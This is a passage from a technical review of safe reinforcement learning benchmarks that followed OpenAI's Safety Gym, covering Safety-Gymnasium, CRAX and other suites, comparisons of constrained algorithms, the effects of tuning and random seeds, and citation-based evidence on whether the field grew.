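Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, presented a successor to Safety Gym at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Their suite uses MuJoCo directly, installs with one command, and keeps all of Safety Gym's robots, tasks and unsafe elements. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which used to shake too much. Scores changed slightly. In PointGoal1, the PPO agent now gets a return of 26.3 and a cost of 48, compared with 25.2 and 53 in OpenAI's version.

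The additions were larger:

- **Robots:** a racing car and Ant, another four-legged robot.
- **Circle:** the robot earns reward by moving along a circle and incurs a cost if it crosses a wall. Achiam and colleagues had used a similar task for CPO in 2017.
- **Velocity:** a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running forwards, and the cost depends on its speed. Researchers already used such tasks widely but had no common code for them.
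- **Several agents:** separate agents each control part of one body. In one version, four agents share the joints of a single Ant.
- **Hands:** one robotic hand throws a ball to another. The cost is 1 whenever a finger joint leaves a restricted range, such as −10° to 10° for a joint that can turn twice as far.
- **Vision:** the agent sees camera images of buildings or racetracks, where Safety Gym offered only simple shapes and barely tested camera support.

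In a smaller change, Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost at each step as a separate value, next to the reward. Safety Gym had put it in a dictionary of extra information, where a programmer could easily overlook it.

The team also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in a separate file. They checked the code against older implementations, including OpenAI's. On four navigation tasks, OpenAI's version of CPO exceeded the cost limit by 99% to 265%, while SafePO's exceeded it by 10% to 75%. SafePO's agents also had lower returns on all four tasks. In PointButton1, their return was 0.12 of PPO's, compared with 0.70 for OpenAI's version. Two implementations of the same algorithm can therefore balance reward and cost very differently, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different papers too closely.

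### Sixteen algorithms on 54 environments

The main comparison used 40 navigation tasks, 6 single-agent velocity tasks and 8 multi-agent velocity tasks, but not the new vision tasks. The cost limit was again 25, and the results tables cover 13 of the 16 algorithms.

The velocity tasks were fairly easy for constrained algorithms. With Ant, PPO had a cost of 944 per episode. Over all six single-agent tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm stayed within the limit on these tasks, but four of the 48 costs they report exceed it. The highest is 60, for TRPO-Lagrangian with the humanoid.

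Navigation was much harder. The next table summarises the scores that Ji and colleagues published for the 20 easier navigation tasks. The last column shows how far each algorithm exceeded the limit, as a share of the limit, averaged over all tasks, with tasks within the limit counted as zero. CPPO-PID and RCPO are also Lagrangian methods. PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS first compute an improved policy, then replace it with a nearby one that meets the limit or that the neural network can represent.

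| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit (of 20) | Median return (PPO = 1) | Average excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.26 | 23% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.66 | 35% |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 0.12 | 49% |
| RCPO | 7 | 0.55 | 45% |
| CPO | 8 | 0.57 | 57% |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.25 | 50% |
| CUP | 11 | 0.25 | 80% |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.30 | 81% |

No algorithm stayed within the limit on all 20 tasks, and the one that did so most often usually earned about a quarter of PPO's return. As in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, CPO exceeded the limit by more than either Lagrangian method. But the gap was much smaller this time, and CPO stayed within the limit on as many tasks as TRPO-Lagrangian did.

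Constrained agents still did poorly with the Doggo robot. In DoggoGoal1, the best agent that stayed within the limit was trained with CPO and scored 12.7, compared with 43.1 for PPO. In DoggoGoal2, no constrained agent scored more than 0.3, while PPO scored 42.

These figures are rough because each score comes from only ten evaluation runs, so a cost of 26 may not differ meaningfully from one of 24. PPO is also a poor baseline for the Push tasks because it barely learned them. Its return in PointPush1 was 0.82, so RCPO's return of 4.35 counts as 5.3 times PPO's.

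Ji and colleagues also tracked costs during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above and far below the limit than CPO. CPPO-PID, which adjusts the penalty using the current error, its rate of change and the accumulated error, spent less time far above the limit. Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on the penalty's starting value and how fast it changes. When several agents shared a body, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of eight tasks, and the multi-agent version of CPO met it on four.

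### Known physics and free software

Many methods from safe control need the equations of motion, which Safety Gym did not supply. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provided them for three simple systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller must keep the system steady or make it follow a set path. Researchers can add disturbances such as noisy sensor readings, wind, or a pole whose length differs from the one in the equations.

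The safety condition is one of the stricter kinds that apply at every step:

c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every step i

where xᵢ is the state and uᵢ the action.

Yuan and colleagues compared standard RL with GP-MPC, a control method that plans ahead using a model and corrects the model from data. They started GP-MPC with a model whose parameters were overestimated by 150%. Even before training, it performed about as well as the RL agents did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. It also needed far fewer examples to reduce constraint violations than PPO with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, though the two ended up similarly safe. Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's data efficiency largely to its prior model. Safety Gym couldn't have measured this advantage because it had no way to give an algorithm such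 a model.

Gronauer (2022) was more concerned with access in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. Most suites depended on MuJoCo, which was proprietary, so he built 16 environments on the free simulator PyBullet. DeepMind then bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the code, which Gronauer acknowledged had largely removed his original motive.

Gronauer's experiments are still useful for judging CPO. He tuned every algorithm separately for each task and found no settings for any of them that worked well across all tasks. Like OpenAI, he used CPO without its learned predictor of failures. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on 13 of 16 tasks, though TRPO-Lagrangian beat all the other constrained algorithms on 10 of them. The missing predictor therefore probably doesn't fully explain CPO's poor results in Safety Gym. Harder tasks and less tuning probably contributed.

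### Camera images and industrial planning

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) replaced Safety Gym's lidar readings with a first-person camera view in the 1990s video game Doom. Tomilin et al. argue that the vision tasks in Safety-Gymnasium all reduce to movement on a flat plane, with hazards that stand still or follow fixed paths. HASARD's six tasks include descending a cave without harmful falls, and hitting moving enemies with rockets while sparing neutral bystanders. Costs also increase with severity, for example with the length of a fall. An optional mode gives any violation immediate consequences.

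Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with six algorithms for 500 million steps per run. In the easiest version of the rocket task, PPO earned a reward of 78.6 with a safety cost of 41. PPO-Lagrangian earned 29.1 with a cost of 5.6, and a version with a PID-controlled penalty earned 43.3 with a cost of 5.0. The PID version was the most reliable across the suite.

Perception accounted for part of the difficulty. When the researchers coloured each type of object uniformly in a weapon-collecting task, reward rose by 21% with a similar safety cost. Adding distance information to the cave task raised the reward of unconstrained PPO by 34%. Practice on easier levels also helped. In one task, an agent that split its training over three levels earned nearly three times as much reward on the hardest level as an agent that trained only there.

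HASARD gives up realistic physics for speed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) keeps realistic physics and reports training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites that run on CPUs.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) brought constrained RL back to operations research, the field that the CMDP came from. Its nine environments cover problems such as switching power plants on and off, blending fuels and scheduling chemical production. Many of the decisions combine discrete choices with continuous amounts, whereas Safety Gym's robots only set motor commands.

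Ramanujam and colleagues ran eight algorithms from OmniSafe, a library that overlaps with SafePO but puts algorithms and environments into one modular framework. Connecting the new environments to it took fewer than 50 lines of code. New suites have a practical reason to keep the same mathematical form, because a suite that adopts this shared interface gets a whole set of algorithms to test.

Unlike Safety Gym, SafeOR-Gym also has a known best score for problems without randomness, because a conventional solver can find the highest reward that satisfies every constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues called an environment solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm came within 35% of that reward and kept violations below 25. At least one algorithm met this standard for inventory management, maintenance scheduling, power plant scheduling and grid storage, but none did for fuel blending or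 for two versions of chemical production scheduling.

That is a generous standard, and the solver had already found the optimum for all of these problems. The researchers suggest that the algorithms struggle because a tiny change in an action can make a feasible plan infeasible, which makes gradual improvement unreliable. TRPO-Lagrangian, from OpenAI's first experiments, performed best overall.

### Maintenance

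OpenAI's Safety Gym repository was still archived in March 2026, and Bullet-Safety-Gym is archived too. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for Bullet-Safety-Gym dates the code's last change to July 2023 and includes a notice that directs users to Safety-Gymnasium.

Development of Safety-Gymnasium has slowed. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium*, the last change came on 27 February 2025. A later entry, Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*, with data from about September 2025, shows no newer changes, though the team may have resumed work since. That entry lists fixed versions of MuJoCo and Gymnasium (the successor to Gym) from around the time of the first release, and does not list support for Python 3.11. Users must download the latest vision and hand environments manually because the files are too large for the usual package service. These problems don't make the suite unusable, but they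 are early forms of the ones that ended Safety Gym's useful life.

### What the successors kept

Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym, HASARD and SafeOR-Gym all adopted the formalism that Ray and colleagues proposed, which uses a separate cost signal and a limit on expected cost. Navigation tasks also remained, and make up 40 of the 54 environments in the Safety-Gymnasium comparison.

This is good evidence that the formalism became a convention among people who build such benchmarks, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's proposal made it one. Safety-Gymnasium was deliberately modeled on Safety Gym, so its use of the same formalism was not an independent choice, and CMDPs and the Circle task both predate Safety Gym. Safe-control-gym, the suite aimed most directly at control engineers, used a constraint on every step instead.

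Later benchmarks seem to have kept some of Safety Gym's settings out of habit. Ray and colleagues chose a cost limit of 25 for simulated robots, where the cost counted unsafe steps. SafeOR-Gym uses the same limit, although its costs add up penalties for things like overfull inventories and unmet electricity demand.

The successors put less emphasis on safe exploration than Safety Gym did. Ray and colleagues scored agents partly on their cost rate during training. Gronauer chose to ignore violations during training, reasoning that a robot trained in a simulator only has to be safe by the time it leaves. The results tables for Safety-Gymnasium and HASARD give return and cost for trained policies only, and SafeOR-Gym ranks algorithms by evaluations after training. Several of these teams plotted costs during training, but none used total training cost to rank algorithms.

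## How far have algorithms advanced on these tasks?

In Safety Gym's first experiments, no algorithm achieved high reward while keeping cost within the limit across the tasks. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed four approaches that each addressed a different weakness. Every team chose its own tasks, limits and settings, so their reported gains are hard to compare. The 2026 benchmark CRAX ran three of the four approaches on the same tests and reproduced only some of their reported gains.

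### Steadying the penalty

The Lagrangian method tends to overshoot the limit and then swing above and below it, as the delivery robot did. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced this to the way the method sets its penalty by adding up past excess cost (integral control). The penalty is therefore still small when the cost first rises sharply, and it stays high for a while after the cost falls.

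They replaced it with a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, C − C_prev))

Here C is the current policy's average cost, C_prev is the average cost at the previous update, and I is the running total of C − d, set to zero whenever the total would be negative. The designer chooses the three strengths K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

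In a constructed example, the limit is 25, all three strengths are 0.1, and the cost stays at 20 before it starts to rise.

| Average cost at each update | Ordinary penalty | PID penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 35 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 |

The PID penalty appears at the second update, while the cost is still within the limit, because the derivative term responds to the rising cost. It is three times the ordinary penalty when the cost peaks and disappears as soon as the cost returns to 20.

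Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, two of them with Doggo. They added up the excess cost over all of training to include harm done while learning. The proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks for a wide range of K_I. A very high K_I also stopped the swings without any extra terms, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. On DoggoGoal2, the new method combined high reward with less excess cost than the ordinary method had at any K_I they tried.

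The comparison was fair in that they also varied the ordinary method's main setting over a wide range. Their claim to have beaten the 2019 results is harder to assess, because they ran the Doggo tasks with limits of 50 to 200, while Ray and colleagues used 25.

Stooke and colleagues also addressed the problem of reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the right penalty becomes ten times larger, so the old settings no longer work. They rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. On PointGoal1, training then progressed almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by ten, divided them by ten or left them unchanged.

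### A simpler alternative to CPO

CPO has to approximate both the reward and the cost of a new policy, then approximate the solution to the resulting optimisation problem. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoided some of these errors with an algorithm called FOCOPS. It first works out the best nearby policy without asking whether a neural network could represent it. That problem has an exact solution, at least when the current policy is within the limit:

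π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp[(A_R(s,a) − λ A_C(s,a)) / τ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s. A_R and A_C measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average action. As before, λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The temperature τ controls how far the new policy moves from the old one.

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions. The bold action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the cautious action has −1 and −2. With τ = 1 and no penalty, the formula raises the probability of the bold action from 50% to 88%. With a penalty of 1, the bold action's score drops from 1 to −1, and its probability falls to 12%.

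FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, using only first derivatives, which take little computation. It skips any state in which the network has already moved too far from the old policy. It adjusts the penalty as the Lagrangian method does. *CSPO* (2026), a later safe RL paper, describes FOCOPS as a primal–dual method, a family that includes Lagrangian methods. FOCOPS mainly changes how the policy responds to a given penalty.

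Zhang and colleagues reported that FOCOPS performed better than CPO on a set of simulated locomotion tasks. They also showed that the ideal policy satisfies CPO's worst-case bound on cost, but that bound is very loose, and the network only approximates the ideal policy. FOCOPS did badly on navigation in the comparison by Ji and colleagues but much better in CRAX.

### A budget for each episode

To make the cost limit hold in almost every episode and not only on average, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, gave the agent one more number to observe, its remaining safety budget z:

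z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

The cost at step t is cₜ, and γ_c is a discount factor, which Sootla and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. With that setting, the budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget is at or above zero, and a fixed penalty at every step instead once the budget is below zero.

An ordinary policy chooses actions based only on the robot's surroundings, so it behaves the same way whether the robot has used 0 or 24 of its 25 units. With z as an input, the policy can take the short route early and become careful when the budget runs low. On a double pendulum task, when the researchers removed z but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed worse.

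In theory, if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, and very large values disrupted training. The learning algorithm needs no change because the extra number and the penalty are both part of the environment. The agent can also handle budgets other than the one it trained on, since the budget is just the starting value of the extra number.

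The double pendulum also shows that a limit on average cost can allow individual episodes with high costs. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian agents learned to be careful from some starting positions and to pursue the task at high cost from others, which kept the average within the limit. On Safety Gym navigation with the Point and Car robots, the Sauté agent exceeded the cost budget in only a few episodes, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO agents exceeded it regularly. Most Sauté episodes earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but a few very cautious ones lowered the average.

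Sootla and colleagues had set the budget at roughly the average cost of an agent trained without constraints, so a limit on average cost barely constrained the other algorithms, and their bad episodes are unsurprising. The result is still good evidence that limiting the average does little to prevent the worst episodes. The researchers acknowledged that their method does not address violations during training.

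### Imagining the consequences

Ray and colleagues had hoped for agents that learn a model of their surroundings. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built such an agent, SafeDreamer, on DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a "world model" from stored experience. One version of SafeDreamer uses this model to plan each action.

1. A neural network compresses the camera images into a compact description of the situation.
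2. The planner generates 500 candidate sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, and the world model predicts their rewards and costs.
3. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, the planner ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.
4. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process for six rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, and then planning starts again.

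Planning takes a lot of computing at every step. Another version uses a Lagrangian penalty to train an ordinary policy inside the world model, so the robot can act without planning. On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera input, it earned about as much reward as earlier world-model methods such as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower cost. It trained for 2 million steps per run, a fifth of what Ray and colleagues used for their simplest robots. On the suite's racetrack task, DreamerV3 without constraints earned a reward of 32.2 at a cost of 56, while SafeDreamer earned 25.3 at a cost of 0.43.

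These are the largest gains of the four approaches, but they come from a different test. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 instead of 25, for both their own method and its rivals. They also gave the agents forward and rear camera views, and changed the state description on tasks without cameras. Their robots were Point, Car and a racing car, none of which has to learn to walk. Legs may be much harder to control than wheels for a method that depends on predicting what happens next, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

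### The 2026 comparison

In CRAX, released in June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology compared seven safe RL methods and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 environments. Three tasks use the Point robot and are derived from Safety-Gymnasium, but with more hazards. In the other five, a humanoid obeys a speed limit or crouches under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps between hazard zones, a six-legged "spider" walks without using some of its feet, and a robotic arm reaches around hazards.

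Each method was trained for 500 million steps in each environment, with ten random seeds. The cost limit was 25, as in 2019. In the next table, a method wins if it has the highest average reward among methods with an average cost below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins (of 24) | Share of environments within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight while over the limit | 8 | 71% |
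| FOCOPS | Penalised update towards an ideal policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty by integral control | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty by PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Tracks a remaining budget | 1 | 25% |

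No method is best on every task. P3O did best in a third of the environments but exceeded the cost limit in more than a quarter. FOCOPS did best on the box-pushing task at every level, but on the easiest spider task it earned a reward of 0.4, compared with 15.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian, which dates from Safety Gym's launch, met the limit most reliably, but often with much less reward. At the middle level of the Goal task, it earned 16.7 with a cost of 7, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost just under 25.

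Some of the wins mean little. At the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which had 34.3, because FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit only once, with a cost of 25.3. At the hardest level of the spider task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1. Unconstrained PPO's two wins came in environments where it stayed within the limit without being trained to, so those environments barely test safety.

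The results for PPOCost support Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties. With the same penalty of 1 per unit of cost, its agents finished the three levels of Goal at costs of 10, 50 and 88. The penalty was needlessly strict at the first level and much too weak at the others.

PPO-Sauté's poor results are probably due largely to one setting. Tomilin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the budget, where Sootla and colleagues had used 1. Dividing by 0.99 makes the remaining budget grow by about 1% per step. If it starts at 25, a robot can be in a hazard one step in five and never run out, for a total cost of 200 over 1,000 steps. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the factor to 0.999, the agent's cost on the easiest Goal task fell from 94 to 0.2, but its reward fell below zero. The method worked on very few tasks as tested, though it may well have a usable setting between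 those two values, or at 1 with a different penalty.

### What tuning did to the ranking

The main CRAX results came from default settings that other researchers had tuned for unconstrained walking robots. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time on the easiest level of three tasks. The most revealing change was to PPO's clip, which limits how much a single update can alter the policy and has nothing to do with safety. The next table gives average rewards after 300 million steps with the default clip of 0.3 and with a clip of 0.1. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip.

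| Method | Goal | Push | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 → 37.2 | 25.3 → 81.2 | 38.0 → 108.7 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 48.8 → 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 → 37.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 28.9 → 116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |

With the default clip, FOCOPS led on all three tasks. With the smaller clip, the three PPO-based methods were slightly ahead on Goal and far ahead on Push, with costs within one unit of the limit. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, reaching 71.2 on Push in a longer run, but was still about ten points behind. Its advantage in the main table therefore came partly from a default clip that lowered the PPO-based methods' scores.

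These sweeps used only three seeds, so small differences in the table may be noise. But changing the clip tripled the reward on Push, which is too large an effect to dismiss for that reason. Once the clip was right, the choice between PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O made almost no difference on that task. Anyone who compares a carefully tuned new algorithm with a default PPO-Lagrangian could easily report a large gain that has little to do with the new idea.

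FOCOPS performs well without that particular adjustment, which is an advantage because each tuning attempt requires another full training run. On a physical robot, that would mean more collisions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

RL results depend on random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the chance events in training. To measure how much, Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task. They expressed the uncertainty as half the width of the average score's 95% confidence interval, given as a percentage of that average.

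This uncertainty averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and fell only slowly after that. With ten seeds it was around 5% for Goal and Circle but still about 30% for Push, the spider and the walker, because some runs never learned a useful policy. Small samples could also understate the uncertainty. On Push and Reach, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

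Ray and colleagues used three seeds, Stooke and colleagues averaged four runs per setting, and the Sauté and SafeDreamer teams each used five. If results on their tasks vary as much as those in CRAX, a lead of 20% or 30% on one task could easily be luck, though SafeDreamer's 94% reduction in cost is too large to dismiss as luck.

Most researchers used few seeds because simulation was slow. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year to run the same number of steps. Limited computing power is therefore becoming a weaker reason to compare algorithms on only three seeds.

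### Camera images and harder levels

CRAX agents normally receive lidar readings or exact joint positions. In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods small camera images, either from the robot's viewpoint or from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no agent learned anything useful, including unconstrained PPO. On Goal, Push and Circle, agents earned less reward with the robot's camera than with lidar, and less still with the outside camera. The constrained agents also stayed within the limit less reliably.

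Tomilin and colleagues conclude that safe learning from images is largely unsolved. This is clearly true of the methods they tested, though much of the difficulty lies in learning from images at all. They did not test any method with a world model, and SafeDreamer, which uses one, reached nearly zero cost from images on easier tasks with fewer hazards. Testing SafeDreamer on CRAX would show whether it can do as well there.

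The team also looked for better ways to train on the hardest levels. In one experiment, agents split their training equally between the three levels of a task, from easiest to hardest. This helped the walker and the crouching humanoid. On Reach it helped every method except PPO-PID, but it made no difference on Goal.

In the other experiment, an agent first learned the hardest level with no constraint and then continued with a safe RL method. This helped the walker, because agents trained with the limit from the start had been too cautious to use the cost they were allowed. On Reach, every method except FOCOPS ended up over the limit, apparently because the unsafe habits persisted. This approach also gives up safe exploration for half of the training. Neither experiment moved an agent between different tasks, so the results don't show whether safe habits survive a change of task, a question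 Ray and colleagues had raised.

### Harm during training

Constrained RL methods have made some progress on reducing harm during training, which was Safety Gym's original subject. Tomilin and colleagues measured four methods' average excess over the cost limit during training, as a share of that limit, at the easiest level. PPO-PID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over. Sootla and colleagues had also found PID control steadier during training but no better than TRPO-Lagrangian at the end. So the benefit that Stooke and colleagues claimed for PID control is real, but it doesn't show up in final scores.

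P3O, the method with the most wins, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but in the same measurements it had the most excess cost of the four methods on every task except Circle. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its excess cost averaged more than 25 per episode, although its final policy was within the cost limit.

Agents also accumulate more total cost during training. A Goal agent in CRAX that averages a cost of 25 per episode accumulates 12.5 million units of cost over 500 million steps, compared with 250,000 over the 10 million steps of a typical Safety Gym run. CRAX measures cost somewhat differently, but that difference is far too small to explain a 50-fold increase. In a fast simulator the additional violations have no practical consequence, so researchers have less reason to develop methods that learn from few mistakes.

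A SafeDreamer agent that averaged a cost of 2 per episode throughout its 2 million training steps would accumulate only 4,000 units. The real total is probably higher, since the world model starts untrained, but Huang and colleagues tracked the cost rate and report safe behaviour from early in training. CRAX also includes SACLag, a Lagrangian method that reuses stored experience, which performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian overall. Because SACLag received the same 500 million steps, the test could not establish whether reusing experience reduces the number of accidents an agent has while learning.

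### The Doggo tasks

Doggo was the hardest test in 2019, and most later work has avoided it. Neither the Sauté nor the SafeDreamer experiments included it, and CRAX has no Doggo robot. Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo to earn good rewards while holding its cost near a limit, which the 2019 Lagrangian agents had failed to do. But their lowest limit was 50, twice the original, and their policy network had a form of memory that may also have helped. The best evidence at the original limit is still the comparison by Ji and colleagues, in which constrained agents earned almost no reward on DoggoGoal2.

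The spider task in CRAX produced a similar failure. At its hardest level, the robot incurs a cost when any of its six feet except the middle pair touches the floor. PPO earned a reward of 15.6 with a cost of 136, and every method that met the cost limit earned 0.1 or less. CRAX doesn't report the best reward a safe policy could earn, so solving this level safely may be close to physically impossible. The Doggo tasks can probably be solved safely, since Doggo can walk and simpler robots can steer around the same hazards.

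## Did the benchmark make research on constrained reinforcement learning grow?

Research on safe RL grew after OpenAI released Safety Gym, but it was already growing before then, and so was machine learning research in general. Safety Gym clearly changed how researchers in the field run their experiments. It is much harder to tell whether it also led to more research, because none of the counts discussed here covers constrained RL alone. Each covers either a wider field, such as safe RL or AI safety, or the citations of a single work.

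### Citation counts

Citations to Safety Gym are weak evidence that it made the field grow. Some papers cite it because they tested an algorithm on it, while others only mention it in a list of existing benchmarks. Even the papers that used it might have existed without it, since Achiam, Chow, Dalal and their colleagues were already publishing before 2019 without a shared suite.

A reliable citation total is also hard to find. OpenAI put the paper on its own website, so databases that mainly track journals and conferences may miss many of its citations. The entry for OpenAI's Safety Gym in the MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical research data, lists 16 items under "Cited In". Some are software packages, and 16 is almost certainly far too low for a benchmark with several successors. Citations of Safety-Gymnasium don't cover the early years, because Ji and colleagues first posted their paper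 in October 2023, almost four years after Safety Gym came out.

An older paper would be a better gauge. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández covers all of safe RL, so a jump in its yearly citations after 2019 would suggest that interest in the field had begun to grow faster. As of June 2026, the open database OpenAlex listed 655 citations of the survey, including 393 from AI, 291 from control engineering and 122 from automotive engineering. (A citing paper can count towards more than one field.) But this is a running total, so it doesn't show how many of the citations came before the benchmark.

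### Safe RL papers by year

The closest thing to a yearly series is a by-product of *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of the kinds of risk that safe RL researchers study. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues searched six digital libraries for papers from January 2017 to August 2022 and found 418. They kept the 72 that proposed or extended an RL method, tested it in an experiment, and appeared in a peer-reviewed venue related to AI.

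The table below counts those 72 papers by year. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, found in *The state of global AI safety research* that the yearly output of AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year. The last column shows how many safe RL papers there would have been if the ten from 2019 had increased at that rate.

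| Year | Safe RL papers in the sample | Expected at 33% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | – |
| 2018 | 9 | – |
| 2019 | 10 | 10 |
| 2020 | 14 | 13 |
| 2021 | 22 | 18 |
| 2022, to August | 15 | 16 |

The sample more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, but AI safety research in general grew at a similar rate, so the increase is weak evidence of a response to Safety Gym. The largest gap between the two, four papers in 2021, could easily be chance with counts this small, and it had gone by 2022. The biggest proportional jump, from 2 papers to 9, came in 2018, before the benchmark existed.

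Safety Gym may still have had an effect, because AI safety was itself growing quickly and safe RL might have fallen behind without a benchmark. The comparison is also rough, since ETO's category covers subjects such as fairness and explainable machine learning. A count of all RL papers from the same six libraries would be a better baseline.

More seriously, the sample isn't really about constrained RL. The search terms were "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", and RL together with risk sensitivity or risk management, but not "constrained". The 72 papers include several on investment portfolios but not the ones that introduced CPO and FOCOPS, two standard constrained RL algorithms. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues identified 178 "risk factors" in the papers and classified 20 of them as constraints and 16 as costs, about a fifth in total. Their largest category, states that the agent should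 avoid, has another 36, some of which may come from constrained RL experiments. Even so, constrained RL could have grown much faster than this sample, or hardly at all, without changing the yearly totals much.

### Growth before the benchmark

A study of publications up to the end of 2019 gives better evidence on the earlier trend. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) collected the data for *AI safety* on 26 January 2020, about nine weeks after OpenAI released Safety Gym, so hardly any paper in their data could have been a response to the benchmark.

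Juric and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for eleven topics in AI safety, ethics and policy. For each topic, they adjusted the search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Safe exploration was one of the smaller topics but growing strongly. They attributed the growth of this and several other topics mainly to applications in fields such as transport, medicine and robotics, and expected safe exploration to become an area of intense research.

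Anyone who had read this forecast in early 2020 would therefore have expected more papers on safe exploration in the following years, with or without Safety Gym. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have made their counts too high or too low, and strong growth is easier from a small base. But these problems affect the size of the trend more than its direction.

*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke and colleagues, describes a steep rise in work by both control and RL researchers. Control researchers had less use for Safety Gym because it lacks equations of motion, so the rise in their work probably had other causes. Some of these, such as cheaper computing and better learning algorithms, would also have helped constrained RL.

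Deep RL as a whole was also expanding. CPO came out in 2017, and its influence was probably still spreading in 2020, when papers that used Safety Gym began to appear. Yearly totals alone can't separate the effect of CPO from that of Safety Gym, which was released two years later.

### Research clusters

Citations are another way to measure a field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown, sorts papers into clusters by their citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used these clusters to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (training a system to infer what people want). They counted safe exploration as part of robustness.

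1. They drew up a list of keywords, including "safe exploration".
2. They selected the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They checked a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers were relevant.

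The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers. None of these clusters was about safe exploration, nor were any of the five that Toner and Acharya dropped at the last step. The three robustness clusters were largely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system fail.

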